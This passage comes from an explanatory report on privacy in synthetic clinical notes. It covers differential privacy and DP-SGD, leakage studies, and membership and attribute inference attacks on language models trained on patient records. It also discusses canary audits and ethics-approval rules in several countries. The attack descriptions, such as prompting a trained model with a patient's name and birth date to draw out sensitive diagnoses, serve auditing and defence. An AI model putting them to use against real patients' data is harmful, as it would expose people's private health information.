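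The trained model can also memorise its training notes. Wu and colleagues tested this by planting five passages of invented personal details in the training set, each repeated 100 times. Three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes after ordinary training, but none did after training with differential privacy, explained below. The test was small, and most personal details would be repeated far less often, but it shows that a generator can copy from its training notes.

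### Scoring the notes inside the hospital

Meoni, Ryffel and de la Clergerie (2025), in *Synthetic Documents for Medical Tasks*, keep the generator outside the hospital and most of the real notes inside. They simulated the arrangement with MIMIC-III, using a section of each discharge summary that describes the patient's recent illness. Three things leave the hospital:

- a seed set of 156 or 235 real documents, with the identifying details replaced
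- the medical keywords from every document, in their original order
- scores for the synthetic documents

The generator, Mistral 7B, learns from the seed set what such documents look like. It then writes four candidates for each keyword list. A scoring model inside the hospital compares the candidates with the real document and returns a score for each. Outside the hospital, the team then trains the generator to favour high-scoring candidates over low-scoring ones. The team did two rounds of this.

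Meoni and colleagues trained software to assign the 100 most common diagnosis codes and scored it by F1 out of 100. Training on the real documents gave 23.0, but including each real document four times, to match the size of the synthetic set, raised the score to 35.0. The first model had probably not trained for long enough, so 35.0 is the fairer baseline. Training on synthetic documents from the second round gave 31.9 or 34.3, depending on the size of the seed set, and a larger mixture from all the rounds gave 37.2. Keywords alone gave 26.6, so the generated prose did contribute something.

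The keywords contain much more information about the patient than the scores, which are only numbers. Documents average 248 words and have an average of 58 keywords each. In the paper's example, the keywords include kidney cancer, the pancreas, chills, rib pain, dark stools, a stent and a bile-duct infection. The synthetic patient is 77 instead of 67, but his illness is much the same. Meoni and colleagues acknowledge a slight risk that some sequences of keywords could identify a patient, and suggest adding noise to them.

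### What differential privacy promises

Removing identifiers protects only against leaks someone has thought of. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output, whatever the record contains and whatever else an outsider knows.

A hospital could train a generator on either of two copies of its archive that are identical except that only one includes Mrs Khan's discharge summary. Training involves chance, so each copy could produce many different generators, some more likely than others. If including her summary hardly changes those probabilities, someone who examines the finished generator can learn very little about whether the training data included it.

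The formal definition puts a number on "hardly". A random process *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including or excluding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection.

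The allowance δ (delta) covers rare failures of the main limit. It should be well below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of records, because a process that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*N*.

The differential privacy guarantee holds however the output is later used, as long as nobody uses the original records again. A hospital can train a generator once under differential privacy and then produce a million notes from it with no further privacy loss.

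#### What an observer could learn

Suppose δ is 0 and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital used Mrs Khan's record. The odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies those odds by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the output with her record and that of the output without it. The definition caps this ratio at e^ε, so the observer's belief can rise to at most

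e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. The limit depends on the starting belief too:

| ε | Most the odds can grow | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

Budgets of 8 are common in studies of text, and on these figures they guarantee almost nothing. But the figures are upper limits on risk, and real attacks may fall far short of them. The bell-shaped noise that most training methods use satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, and quoting only one pair leaves out information. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the fuller description to calculate tighter limits. In an example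 from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, the usual conversion from ε puts the highest possible risk at 99%, while the newer method proves that it is no more than 26%. A large ε therefore guarantees little on its own, but a fuller analysis of the same training may support a stronger guarantee.

### Training with noise

The usual way to train a language model under differential privacy is called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of examples and works out a gradient for each one, meaning the change to the model's internal numbers that would most improve its predictions on that example. It then adjusts the model by the average. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

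1. Compute a separate gradient *g* for each example in the batch.
2. Clip it. If its length is greater than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. Adjust the model by the noisy result.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Without clipping, one very unusual note could pull the model so far that no reasonable amount of noise would hide it. Clipping limits every note's pull to *C*, so the programmer knows how much noise is enough. The simplest way to calculate the running total is to add up the ε of every step, but over thousands of steps this produces a huge number. DP-SGD comes with a more exact accounting method that gives a much smaller total for the same noise.

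The procedure works best for patterns that many notes share, because those notes' gradients point the same way and add up, while the noise stays the same size. A detail found in only one note affects only one clipped gradient, which the noise is meant to hide. But this also means that a disease with three cases in the archive will probably leave little trace in the generator.

### One note or one patient?

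The definition protects "one record", and whoever applies it has to decide what counts as a record. Most work on clinical text counts each note as one, although patients are the ones who need protection and a patient may have many notes.

Suppose a generator has a guarantee of ε = 1 per note, and Mrs Khan has 30 notes. Removing one of them can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e. To remove her from the archive altogether, the hospital has to take out all 30, and the factors multiply:

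e × e × … × e (30 times) = e³⁰

The guarantee for her as a person is therefore only ε = 30. Since e³⁰ is about ten trillion, this guarantee puts no practical limit on what an observer could conclude. Her notes may also repeat the same facts, such as a rare diagnosis copied from visit to visit, which gives the model 30 chances to learn them.

A hospital can fix this by limiting the number of notes per patient, or by treating all of a patient's notes as one record and clipping their combined gradient. Either approach reduces accuracy somewhat. The hospital could also aim for ε = 1/30 per note, but that requires far more noise.

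Wu and colleagues state that Term2Note's privacy guarantee is per note. MIMIC-IV averages about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient. A privacy budget of 8 per note becomes 16 for a patient with two summaries in the training set, and more for people who are often in hospital.

### Do identifiers still get through?

Names may still appear in synthetic notes even when a privacy guarantee covers the records. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, using the 1,304 notes of the 2014 i2b2 set, in which realistic substitutes replace the real identifiers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with privacy budgets of 1, 4 and 8, and also without differential privacy. The fine-tuning left the original models unchanged and adjusted only a small number of added parameters.

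The models then generated notes from key phrases, much as in Chuang and colleagues' study. The team removed known identifiers from the phrases and checked whether each synthetic note contained any from the real note that had supplied them. The table shows the average number of real notes affected, out of 1,304, with the shorter of two prompt lengths:

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
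|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

GPT-2 leaked clearly less under tighter privacy budgets. For Llama 3.1, the budget made almost no difference, and leaks affected about 2% of the notes even at ε = 1. With longer prompts, Llama 2 leaked slightly more at ε = 1 than without any protection. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic notes do not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard.

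They do not think the mathematics failed. The noise hides whether a whole note was in the training set, but the test checks for single words, many of which the models would have known already. In one of their examples, a real patient works at "Alaska Air". The prompt contained "Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could have done without training on the note. Some of the matches in the table may be similar coincidences. Giving the same prompts to a model that had never trained on the notes would have shown how many, but the study didn't do this.

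The prompts mattered more than the privacy budget. When the team left identifiers in the key phrases, the number of affected notes rose to between 257 and 323 for the Llama models, at every budget. This is a weakness in the whole design, because differential privacy covered only the training, and the key phrases came from real notes with no noise added. The model's ε therefore does not apply to the synthetic notes. Term2Note has the same gap when its users skip the noise on the medical terms.

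The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it appears from the ε values. The 1,304 notes come from only 296 patients, or about 4.4 notes each, so ε = 1 per note becomes about 4.4 for the average patient, and ε = 8 becomes about 35. The team also set δ at exactly 1/*N*, the level at which the definition of differential privacy would allow publishing a random record.

The quality of the Llama models' text changed little with the privacy budget. On BLEU-1, which measures the share of words in common with the real note, Llama 3.1 scored about 0.21 to 0.22 at every budget and 0.25 without differential privacy. GPT-2's score fell further, from 0.33 without differential privacy to 0.24 with it. GPT-2 also included only 5% or 6% of the requested phrases under differential privacy, compared with 24% otherwise, while Llama 3.1 included about a fifth either way. The Llama models may have changed less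 because they could already write a passable clinical note and learned little from 1,304 more. Sarkar and colleagues did not train any software on the synthetic notes or ask clinicians to judge them.

They recommend de-identifying the notes before training, filtering the output afterwards, and using differential privacy as an additional layer. Protecting each token separately would address the leaks more directly, but they consider it currently impractical for large models.

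### What the noise costs

*Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) compares the task scores of two generators. One is a language model trained with DP-SGD. The other, AUG-PE, needs no training. A language model writes a batch of texts, each private document counts as a vote for the generated text most similar to it, and the program adds noise to the vote totals. The texts with the highest totals become the starting point for the next batch.

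The private data included 620 discharge summaries, labelled for obesity and related illnesses, and about 5,100 social media posts about the side effects of drugs. The team trained three classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. These are the average F1 scores out of 100:

| Training data | Discharge summaries | Posts about drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 73.1 | 80.7 |
| DP-SGD generator, no noise | 54.9 | 69.5 |
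| DP-SGD generator, ε = 4 | 53.2 | 41.6 |
| DP-SGD generator, ε = 1 | 53.7 | 40.8 |
| AUG-PE, no noise | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| AUG-PE, ε = 4 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| AUG-PE, ε = 1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 53.2 | 41.8 |

On the posts, adding privacy clearly reduced performance. At ε = 4, the DP-SGD generator's text was no more useful than guessing, while AUG-PE lost only a few points. On the discharge summaries, both generators were barely better than guessing even without noise, so adding privacy could make the results only slightly worse. The summaries average nearly 2,000 tokens each, and 620 of them is very little to learn from.

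*SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark from an overlapping team, covers nine specialist datasets, including discharge summaries from MIMIC. No method was best throughout, and the team concludes that private text generation remains unsolved. They also found some evidence of whether particular records were in the training data, even under strict privacy budgets. One possible reason is that the ε guarantee covers only the private training, so it does not protect any hospital notes, or copies of them, that were already in the model's original training data.

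Term2Note's results look much better. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on both benchmarks, tested software that sorts notes into 20 broad groups of diagnosis codes. The software scored 57.0 after training on real notes. After training on Term2Note's notes, it scored 49.2 with no noise, 52.3 at ε = 8, 54.8 at ε = 5 and 51.9 at ε = 2. The last three versions protected both the terms and the training. Noise can't have improved the notes, so the differences are probably mostly chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are unstable.

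The baseline is also low because only 204 real notes were available for this test, so the software trained on about 160 and was tested on about 40 at a time. It is much easier for synthetic notes to match the results of training on 160 real notes than on the 122,000 that the hospital's own developers could use. Two physicians who read samples of 20 synthetic notes each found many plausible, but also found conflicting medications, and omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, described as an antibiotic.

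A classifier can score well on synthetic notes that contain little new information, because modern language models have already learned a good deal about common diseases. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by using details of fictional creatures and news from after the models' training, which the models could not have learned already. Each fact appeared in roughly 200 or more separate documents, so differential privacy does not require hiding it. Synthetic text made without privacy protection passed on much of this knowledge to a newly trained model. The leading private methods generally did not, even at ε = 100.

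That experiment didn't use clinical notes, but the result matters for hospitals. A hospital may want its synthetic notes to show how its own patients differ from textbook cases, and current privacy-preserving methods tend to lose that kind of information.

### Can a private scorer have a formal guarantee?

Meoni and colleagues' system has no differential privacy guarantee. Its scorer returns exact numbers, each of which depends on a single real document. Changing that document would change the score, and no randomness masks the difference, so no finite ε applies. Nobody has proved a limit on what the scores reveal, especially over several rounds and alongside the keywords, though this doesn't mean that anyone could easily reconstruct a note from its scores.

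Adding noise can make the privacy protection provable. *DP-RFT* (2026) also trains a generator on similarity scores, but it treats the private documents' scores as votes and adds noise before the generator receives the result as a reward. The generator could learn to earn high similarity scores with poor text, so a candidate earns a reward only if it also passes a separate check against its prompt.

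When thousands of documents vote, each has little influence on the total, so modest noise added to the total can hide any one document's influence. A score based on one document needs much more noise because no other documents contribute to it. Ma and Rajtmajer's method, for example, produces several abstract versions of each private text, scores their similarity to the original from 0 to 1, adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. By their formula, a budget of ε = 1 for their 8,948 Reddit posts requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8, nearly five times the whole range of the scores, which makes the choice close to random.

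Ma and Rajtmajer's formal guarantee also covers only the choice between versions. Each version is a condensed form of the private text, so the chosen one still contains some of the original. They rely on filters and tests for the remaining protection. A hospital that wanted a guarantee for Meoni and colleagues' entire system would likewise have to protect the keywords and seed documents as well as the scores.

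## Can synthetic notes reveal information about real patients?

Synthetic notes can reveal information about real patients if they were generated using real records. How much they reveal depends on the method, what an outsider already knows, and whether the outsider can query the model that wrote the notes or has only the notes themselves. Few generators of clinical text have a formal privacy guarantee that covers the whole process, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who act as outsiders and try to extract patient information.

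### What can leak

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on its records and publishes 10,000 synthetic notes. One of them, about a broken hip, ends with "daughter Maureen Tolley, 01632 960417". If the model copied this from a real note, any reader could ring the patient's daughter without already knowing anything about the patient. The package *SynthTextEval* (2025) measures such copying as the percentage of names and other identifiers in the training data that reappear in the output. It also counts how often the surrounding words reappear with them, which is stronger evidence of copying because a model could produce "Maureen" without having seen this patient's note.

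Models trained on patient records can reproduce details from them. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals to train models to suggest diagnoses. The models regenerated 3,192 identifiers from those records. The team read 200 of the outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships and stigmatised diagnoses.

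Another synthetic note has no identifiers, but describes a beekeeper in his eighties who lost an arm in a baling machine and later had a heart transplant. Neighbours who already know some of these facts would recognise him and learn the rest from the note, perhaps that he drinks heavily.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the generator's training data. Suppose a hospital trained its generator only on the records of patients with HIV, and a man's employer has a copy of his discharge summary for a broken wrist, which doesn't mention HIV. If the employer can work out that the summary was in the training data, the employer learns that he has HIV. To do this, the employer needs all or much of the summary, access to the generator or its output, and usually some similar notes for comparison. Membership matters much less if the hospital used everybody's records,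 because it then reveals only that the man was once a patient there.

An outsider may also want to learn something new about a person they can already identify, which researchers call attribute inference. For example, a woman's colleague knows her name, her date of birth and the day she saw Dr Okafor, and wants to know why she went. The colleague could look for a synthetic note that reproduces those details along with her diagnosis, or prompt the generator with the details to see if it supplies the diagnosis.

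A correct guess isn't always a leak, though. If the notes show that heavy smokers with a chronic cough often have lung disease, a reader may correctly guess that a neighbour who smokes heavily and has a chronic cough has it too, even if the neighbour has never been to that hospital.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider would have to know about a patient to get a model to disclose sensitive diagnoses. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 family-practice notes from 26,948 patients that still contained identifying details. They gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses. To distinguish leaks from correct guesses, they compared patients in the training data with similar patients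 outside it.

The model did no better than chance when given only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status. When given the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice, it scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An appointment reminder could contain all of those details. The model also copied text from the patient's real notes in 95.9% of its attempts, although 36% of the overlapping text was template wording such as "Negative for chest pain".

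This was close to a worst case, because every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis and the outsider could prompt the model directly. The same attack would be much harder if a hospital removed names before training and published only the notes.

### How researchers measure membership inference

To measure how well a membership attack works, researchers need to know which records were used for training. They therefore train a model on some records and hold back similar ones. The attack gives each record a score, and a higher score means the record is more likely to have been in the training data.

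The usual summary is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen held-back one. Guessing gives 0.5. Some studies report the attacker's advantage instead:

advantage = share of training records correctly flagged − share of held-back records wrongly flagged

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1.

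Both figures are averages, and an average can hide a few people who are completely exposed. Suppose an attack always recognises 10 of 1,000 patients in the training data and can only guess about the other 990. Its AUC is

(10 × 1 + 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.505

which looks like guesswork. A more telling figure is the share of training records that the attack flags when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Here that would be about 2%, or twice what guessing would achieve, but it still wouldn't show which patients were at risk.

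In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured the risk for each patient separately. For each of seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart tracings and emergency department records, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random subsets of the patients. They then compared the confidence of models that had trained on a record with that of models that had not. On average, an attacker could do little better than guessing, but every dataset had a small group of patients whom an attacker could identify almost perfectly.

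Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with a small model to about one in ten with a much larger one. The risk also differed between groups. In the emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle said that privacy that only works on average "has little meaning".

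These models produced diagnoses, not notes, so the figures don't carry over to synthetic text, but the problem with averages does. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) reviewed four prominent generators of coded patient records and found that the developers of all four had reported the result of a membership test as a single overall score. The tests also used such different methods that their results are hard to compare.

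### Do useful notes carry the same risk as real ones?

In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) ran a membership attack on both real and synthetic clinical notes. They concluded that synthetic notes nearly as useful as real ones raise similar privacy concerns.

They trained a classifier on up to 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. For each note, the classifier produces 50 probabilities, one per code, and its predictions tend to be more confident for notes it was trained on. The attacker is a second program trained to detect this difference. It uses the classifier's probabilities for a person's note to predict whether the note was in the training data.

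On the de-identified real notes, the attacker's advantage was 0.47 and the AUC was 0.79. The missing names made no difference, because the attack depends on the content of the whole note. Sarkar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis, in which a membership attack worked about equally well whether or not the notes had false names. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that such attacks can't measure the benefit of changing names, while Sarkar and colleagues concluded that changing names doesn't prevent the attack. They can both be right, since false names protect against someone reading the notes but do little against someone who already has a copy of one.

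The team converted 4,033 real training notes to lower case, removed the numbers and extracted key phrases, much as Chuang and colleagues did. For each note, it then instructed GPT-3.5 to write a 2,250-word description of a patient that contained the phrases in their original order. The team trained the classifier on these synthetic notes and tested it on real ones. For the privacy test, the team gave the classifier the original real notes to see whether the attacker could tell which of them the phrases came from.

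These are the main results, using the later of two versions of GPT-3.5. The F1 scores are for assigning codes to real notes.

| Training notes | F1 | Attacker's advantage | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,066 real, up to 4,000 tokens each | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 4,033 real, up to 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 4,033 real, up to 1,500 tokens | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 key phrases | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
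| Synthetic, 500 key phrases | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, 250 key phrases | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The synthetic notes are most fairly compared with the 4,033 real notes of up to 3,000 tokens. They were nearly as useful as those notes and nearly as vulnerable to the attack. So GPT-3.5's rewriting gave patients almost no protection against this attack, even though it replaced most of the sentences.

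That result is convincing for this way of making notes, but it doesn't establish a general rule. Each synthetic note was built from the phrases of one real note. Those phrases made the notes useful but also revealed information about the patients, so usefulness and risk were bound to rise together. A generator that learned only what thousands of notes have in common could make notes more useful without making them riskier. The table also contains a counterexample, in which synthetic notes made from 250 phrases beat the shortened real notes on both usefulness and privacy, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether other methods could do better.

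It is also unclear how much danger an advantage of 0.34 or 0.47 represents. The attacker had to have the patient's real note already, and the attack program learned from the classifier's own training notes, correctly labelled, which a real outsider would not have. The team chose this set-up to capture the worst case.

The reliability of an attacker's guesses also depends on how many of the people the attacker checks were in the training data. An attacker with an advantage of 0.47 might flag 70% of the training notes and 23% of the others. If half of the people checked were in the training data, about 75% of those flagged would have been in it. If only 1% were, about 3% of those flagged would have been.

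In another respect, the study probably understates the risk. The team attacked a classifier trained on the synthetic notes, whereas a hospital that wanted to help researchers would publish the notes themselves. Someone with a copy of a real note could then search the synthetic ones for the same phrases in the same order. The team didn't test this approach, but it sounds much easier.

### Planting records and looking for traces

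An auditor can check a generator by planting made-up records, known as canaries, in the training data and looking for signs of them in the output. The test puts no real patient at risk, and the auditor knows exactly what to look for. Wu and colleagues planted five canary passages to test Term2Note. They searched the synthetic notes for copies, and they also ranked one canary among 10,000 candidate texts by the probability the model assigned to each. It ranked first after ordinary training and 3,425th after training with differential privacy.

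Searching synthetic text for copied passages can miss much of what it reveals about the training records. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on film reviews and news articles containing planted records, and tried to detect those records using only the model's synthetic text. In their most successful attack, they counted how often pairs of words occurred together in the synthetic text and calculated how well a planted record fitted those counts. The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news.

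A person reading the synthetic text would not have noticed any copying from the planted reviews. Of the 47 runs of four consecutive words in a 50-word planted review, an average of 4.9 appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the review had been in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it had not.

Attacks on the model worked far better than attacks on the synthetic text, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.999. A planted record had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data for the synthetic text to expose it as much as the model did. This is a good reason for a hospital to publish only the synthetic notes and keep the model private.

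The type of planted record also mattered. The model memorised very strange text best, but its output rarely contained traces of it because ordinary prompts don't lead to strange text. Records with a normal beginning and an unusual ending often left the clearest traces. An auditor who plants random strings of characters may therefore underestimate the risk to a patient whose note starts with chest pain and ends with an unusual detail.

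Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, developed a stronger test. They trained a model on Enron company emails and 3,000 planted messages, held back another 3,000 messages, and had the model write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails alone and measured whether it assigned higher probability to the planted messages than to the held-back ones. This test detected far more leakage than counting word pairs did. Given the first 50 tokens of a planted message, the second model could sometimes complete the next ten, even though it had never trained on the original. As in the earlier study, an attacker with access to the first model could learn considerably more.

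Neither of these studies used medical text. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, came closer by using 5,000 fictional patient records from Synthea. They added 100 patients, each taking a drug with an invented name, such as "Mabsartinib", and included some of their records up to 64 times. They altered the records in several ways, trained models on the altered versions, and tested whether the models had learned which patient took which drug.

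Removing names, addresses and other identifiers gave little protection, because the secret was a drug and the software left it in. Paraphrasing each record with a language model told to preserve every medical fact also left the drug in. Rewriting worked best when the model was told to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible alternative. This reduced leakage substantially, and the trained models predicted other medical records almost as well as before. Leakage can therefore be reduced to some extent without losing much usefulness, which is further evidence against treating the conclusion of *De-identification is not enough* as a rule.

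However, a made-up drug name is easy to remove with such an instruction. The beekeeper's age, job, injury and transplant are each ordinary enough to be left in, and only the combination identifies him. Zhao and colleagues also note that their rewriting has no formal guarantee.

Stibbe and colleagues propose a test that measures memorisation for each patient. They add a random label, A or B, to the end of every training record. Since the label has nothing to do with the patient's illness, a model can only predict it reliably by memorising that record. They tried the test on a model they had deliberately overtrained on the coded records of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference for the right label, the average was 0.969 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. This shows that the test works when a model has memorised a great deal. Its results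 on a normally trained generator, or on free text, are still unknown.

### Notes generated from scratch

Nobody can use these attacks to find a hospital's patients in SynGP500 or in NHS England's synthetic notes, because the generator received no hospital records. The remaining concern, which Songsiritat concedes, is that the language model's training data may have included clinical text.

Li and colleagues tested whether models had memorised clinical text by giving them the beginnings of real documents from MIMIC-III and comparing their continuations with the originals. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, had apparently memorised almost none of MIMIC-III, reproducing a run of 30 tokens from the real text in 0.1% of cases. Me-LLaMA, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text that included clinical notes, did so in 15.3% of cases. Me-LLaMA was also larger (13 billion parameters against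 7 billion), but size alone is unlikely to explain a 150-fold difference.

The evidence on newer commercial models is less clear. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis in emergency departments, includes a check for memorisation using 200 radiology reports from MIMIC. The team cut each report off halfway through its findings and had the models continue it. Runs of ten tokens matched the original exactly at a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 3.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. There were no such matches when the team compared the same continuations with a different report chosen at random. The longest match was only twelve tokens, which could easily be a standard phrase in radiology. The team concluded that this was too little to establish memorisation, but they couldn't rule out that the models had seen the reports before.

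Neither study tested GPT-5 or GPT-4o, the models used to generate the field's most common examples of notes written from scratch, such as SynGP500 and SimSUM. Both studies prompted models with real reports, which makes memorised text easier to find, but nobody does this when generating notes from a curriculum. MIMIC contains no names, so a model that recited it would probably expose very little. The more worrying possibility is that a model has learned identifiable medical details from elsewhere, such as a leaked file or a patient's posts on a public forum. These tests can't detect that, because nobody outside the company that trained the model has the originals to compare with its output.

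#### Leaks and coincidences

SynGP500 includes a note about a 57-year-old tiler with diabetes and a swollen knee. Australia has many tilers, so one of them may well match this description, and his friends might think the note was about him. The match would be a coincidence, not a leak, because GPT-5 would have written the same note even if the real man had never seen a doctor. His friends can learn nothing reliable about him from it, and any further details, such as missed appointments, are fictional.

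A synthetic note can harm a real person even if it matches them only by coincidence. A reader who finds a note with that person's name and town may believe what it says about their drinking. Clearly labelling notes as synthetic would help, and so would checking generated names and addresses together for combinations that are too specific. Whether the law treats such a note as personal data is a separate question.

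A reader usually can't tell from a synthetic note alone whether a match with a real record is a leak or a coincidence. Researchers therefore measure how often matches occur when no leak is possible. Ronaghi and colleagues did this by including patients who were not in the training data, and *EarlyDx* did it by comparing each continuation with an unrelated report.

### When a test finds nothing

A successful attack proves that information leaked, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with this amount of knowledge, didn't work on these records. Meeus and colleagues describe an audit as giving a lower bound on the risk. On the Enron emails, for example, an auditor who had only counted word pairs would have reported much less leakage from the same synthetic text than the stronger test did. Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result "a necessary but often insufficient condition"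 for privacy, and also recommend formal methods such as differential privacy.

Small tests are particularly weak evidence. With differential privacy, none of Term2Note's five planted passages leaked. But if each passage had a 45% chance of leaking, independently of the others, all five would still stay hidden about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

So the planted passages alone can't rule out a leak rate of nearly 50%, and Term2Note's formal guarantee is better evidence. With 3,000 planted records and no leaks, the same calculation would lower the upper limit to about 0.1%. Even then, that limit would apply only to patients whose records resembled the planted ones, and only to outsiders who used the same attack.

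## When can synthetic notes be made, shared and used without ethics approval?

Songsiritat released SynGP500 for research and teaching with no requirement for ethics approval. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Ethics review protects people who take part in research or whose information researchers use.
2. The patient in a synthetic note does not exist.
3. Research that uses only synthetic notes therefore has nobody to protect and needs no review.

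The patient in a synthetic note is always fictional, but the note may have been made using real people's information. The case for not requiring ethics approval is strongest for notes generated from scratch. A hospital that generates notes from its records is using real patients' information, whatever the notes contain. Whether someone who downloads a finished dataset needs approval depends on how its makers produced the notes and how much the notes reveal about real patients.

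Research on synthetic notes can still involve real people. Suppose a university team asks 20 GPs to look for mistakes in summaries of SynGP500 notes, which describe fictional patients, then publishes how many mistakes they missed. The GPs are research participants, so the team may need approval even though the notes alone wouldn't require it.

### Who counts as a person in the research?

#### The United States

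The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers research on "human subjects". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information by dealing with them directly, for example in an interview or a drug trial, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

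SynGP500's tiler with the swollen knee is not a living individual, so a researcher who studies his note has no human subject. The definition of a human subject also excludes real patients who have died, although HIPAA protects their records for 50 years after death. It excludes living patients too if the researcher cannot readily link the records to them, which is why American researchers can often study de-identified notes without a full ethics review.

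The word "generate" could mean that the exemption doesn't cover some synthetic notes. If a model trained on hospital records wrote a note containing a living patient's name and real diagnosis, the researcher running it would arguably have generated identifiable private information.

#### The European Union

The GDPR is a privacy law and leaves most decisions about ethics review to national law and institutions. It still matters here because it does not apply to anonymous information, which its introductory text describes as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, one has to consider every means of identifying them that the data's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

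The GDPR test is broader than the American one, which depends on what the researcher could readily find out. A researcher in another country wouldn't recognise the one-armed beekeeper with the heart transplant, but his neighbours would. Under the GDPR, their knowledge might be enough to make the note personal data.

*Synthetic data in health-related research* introduces work by the PHG Foundation, a British health-policy think tank. The UK's medicines regulator commissioned the foundation to assess whether, or in what circumstances, synthetic health data might count as personal data. The question arises because developers generate much of this data from real patients' records. The foundation advises developers that they may still need to consider privacy even when the data is synthetic.

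#### Australia

SynGP500 is Australian, so the most relevant test is in the National Health and Medical Research Council's (NHMRC) *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025). NHMRC is a government body that funds medical research, and researchers must comply with the statement to receive its money. The 2025 edition came into effect on 23 June 2026, about six months after the release of SynGP500.

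The statement defines human research as research "with or about people, or their data or biospecimens". A person can be a participant without knowing it, for example if researchers can access that person's records in identifiable form. Work that is not human research, such as research that uses only published information or aggregate data, does not need ethics review.

Songsiritat's sources fit this description well. The GP curriculum is a published document, and the BEACH percentages are published aggregate figures from which nobody could identify a patient. The planned comparison with real GP notes is different because it requires access to patients' records.

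### Generating notes from scratch

SynD, a group of Australian data specialists set up by the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, makes much the same distinction. Its *Draft Synthetic Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) defines synthetic health data as data that imitates real health data and uses real health data as an input. The definition excludes "mock data", which somebody has entirely and intentionally made up, even if they used a statistical model to do it. SynD considers the privacy risk of mock data low enough that the framework's checks are unnecessary.

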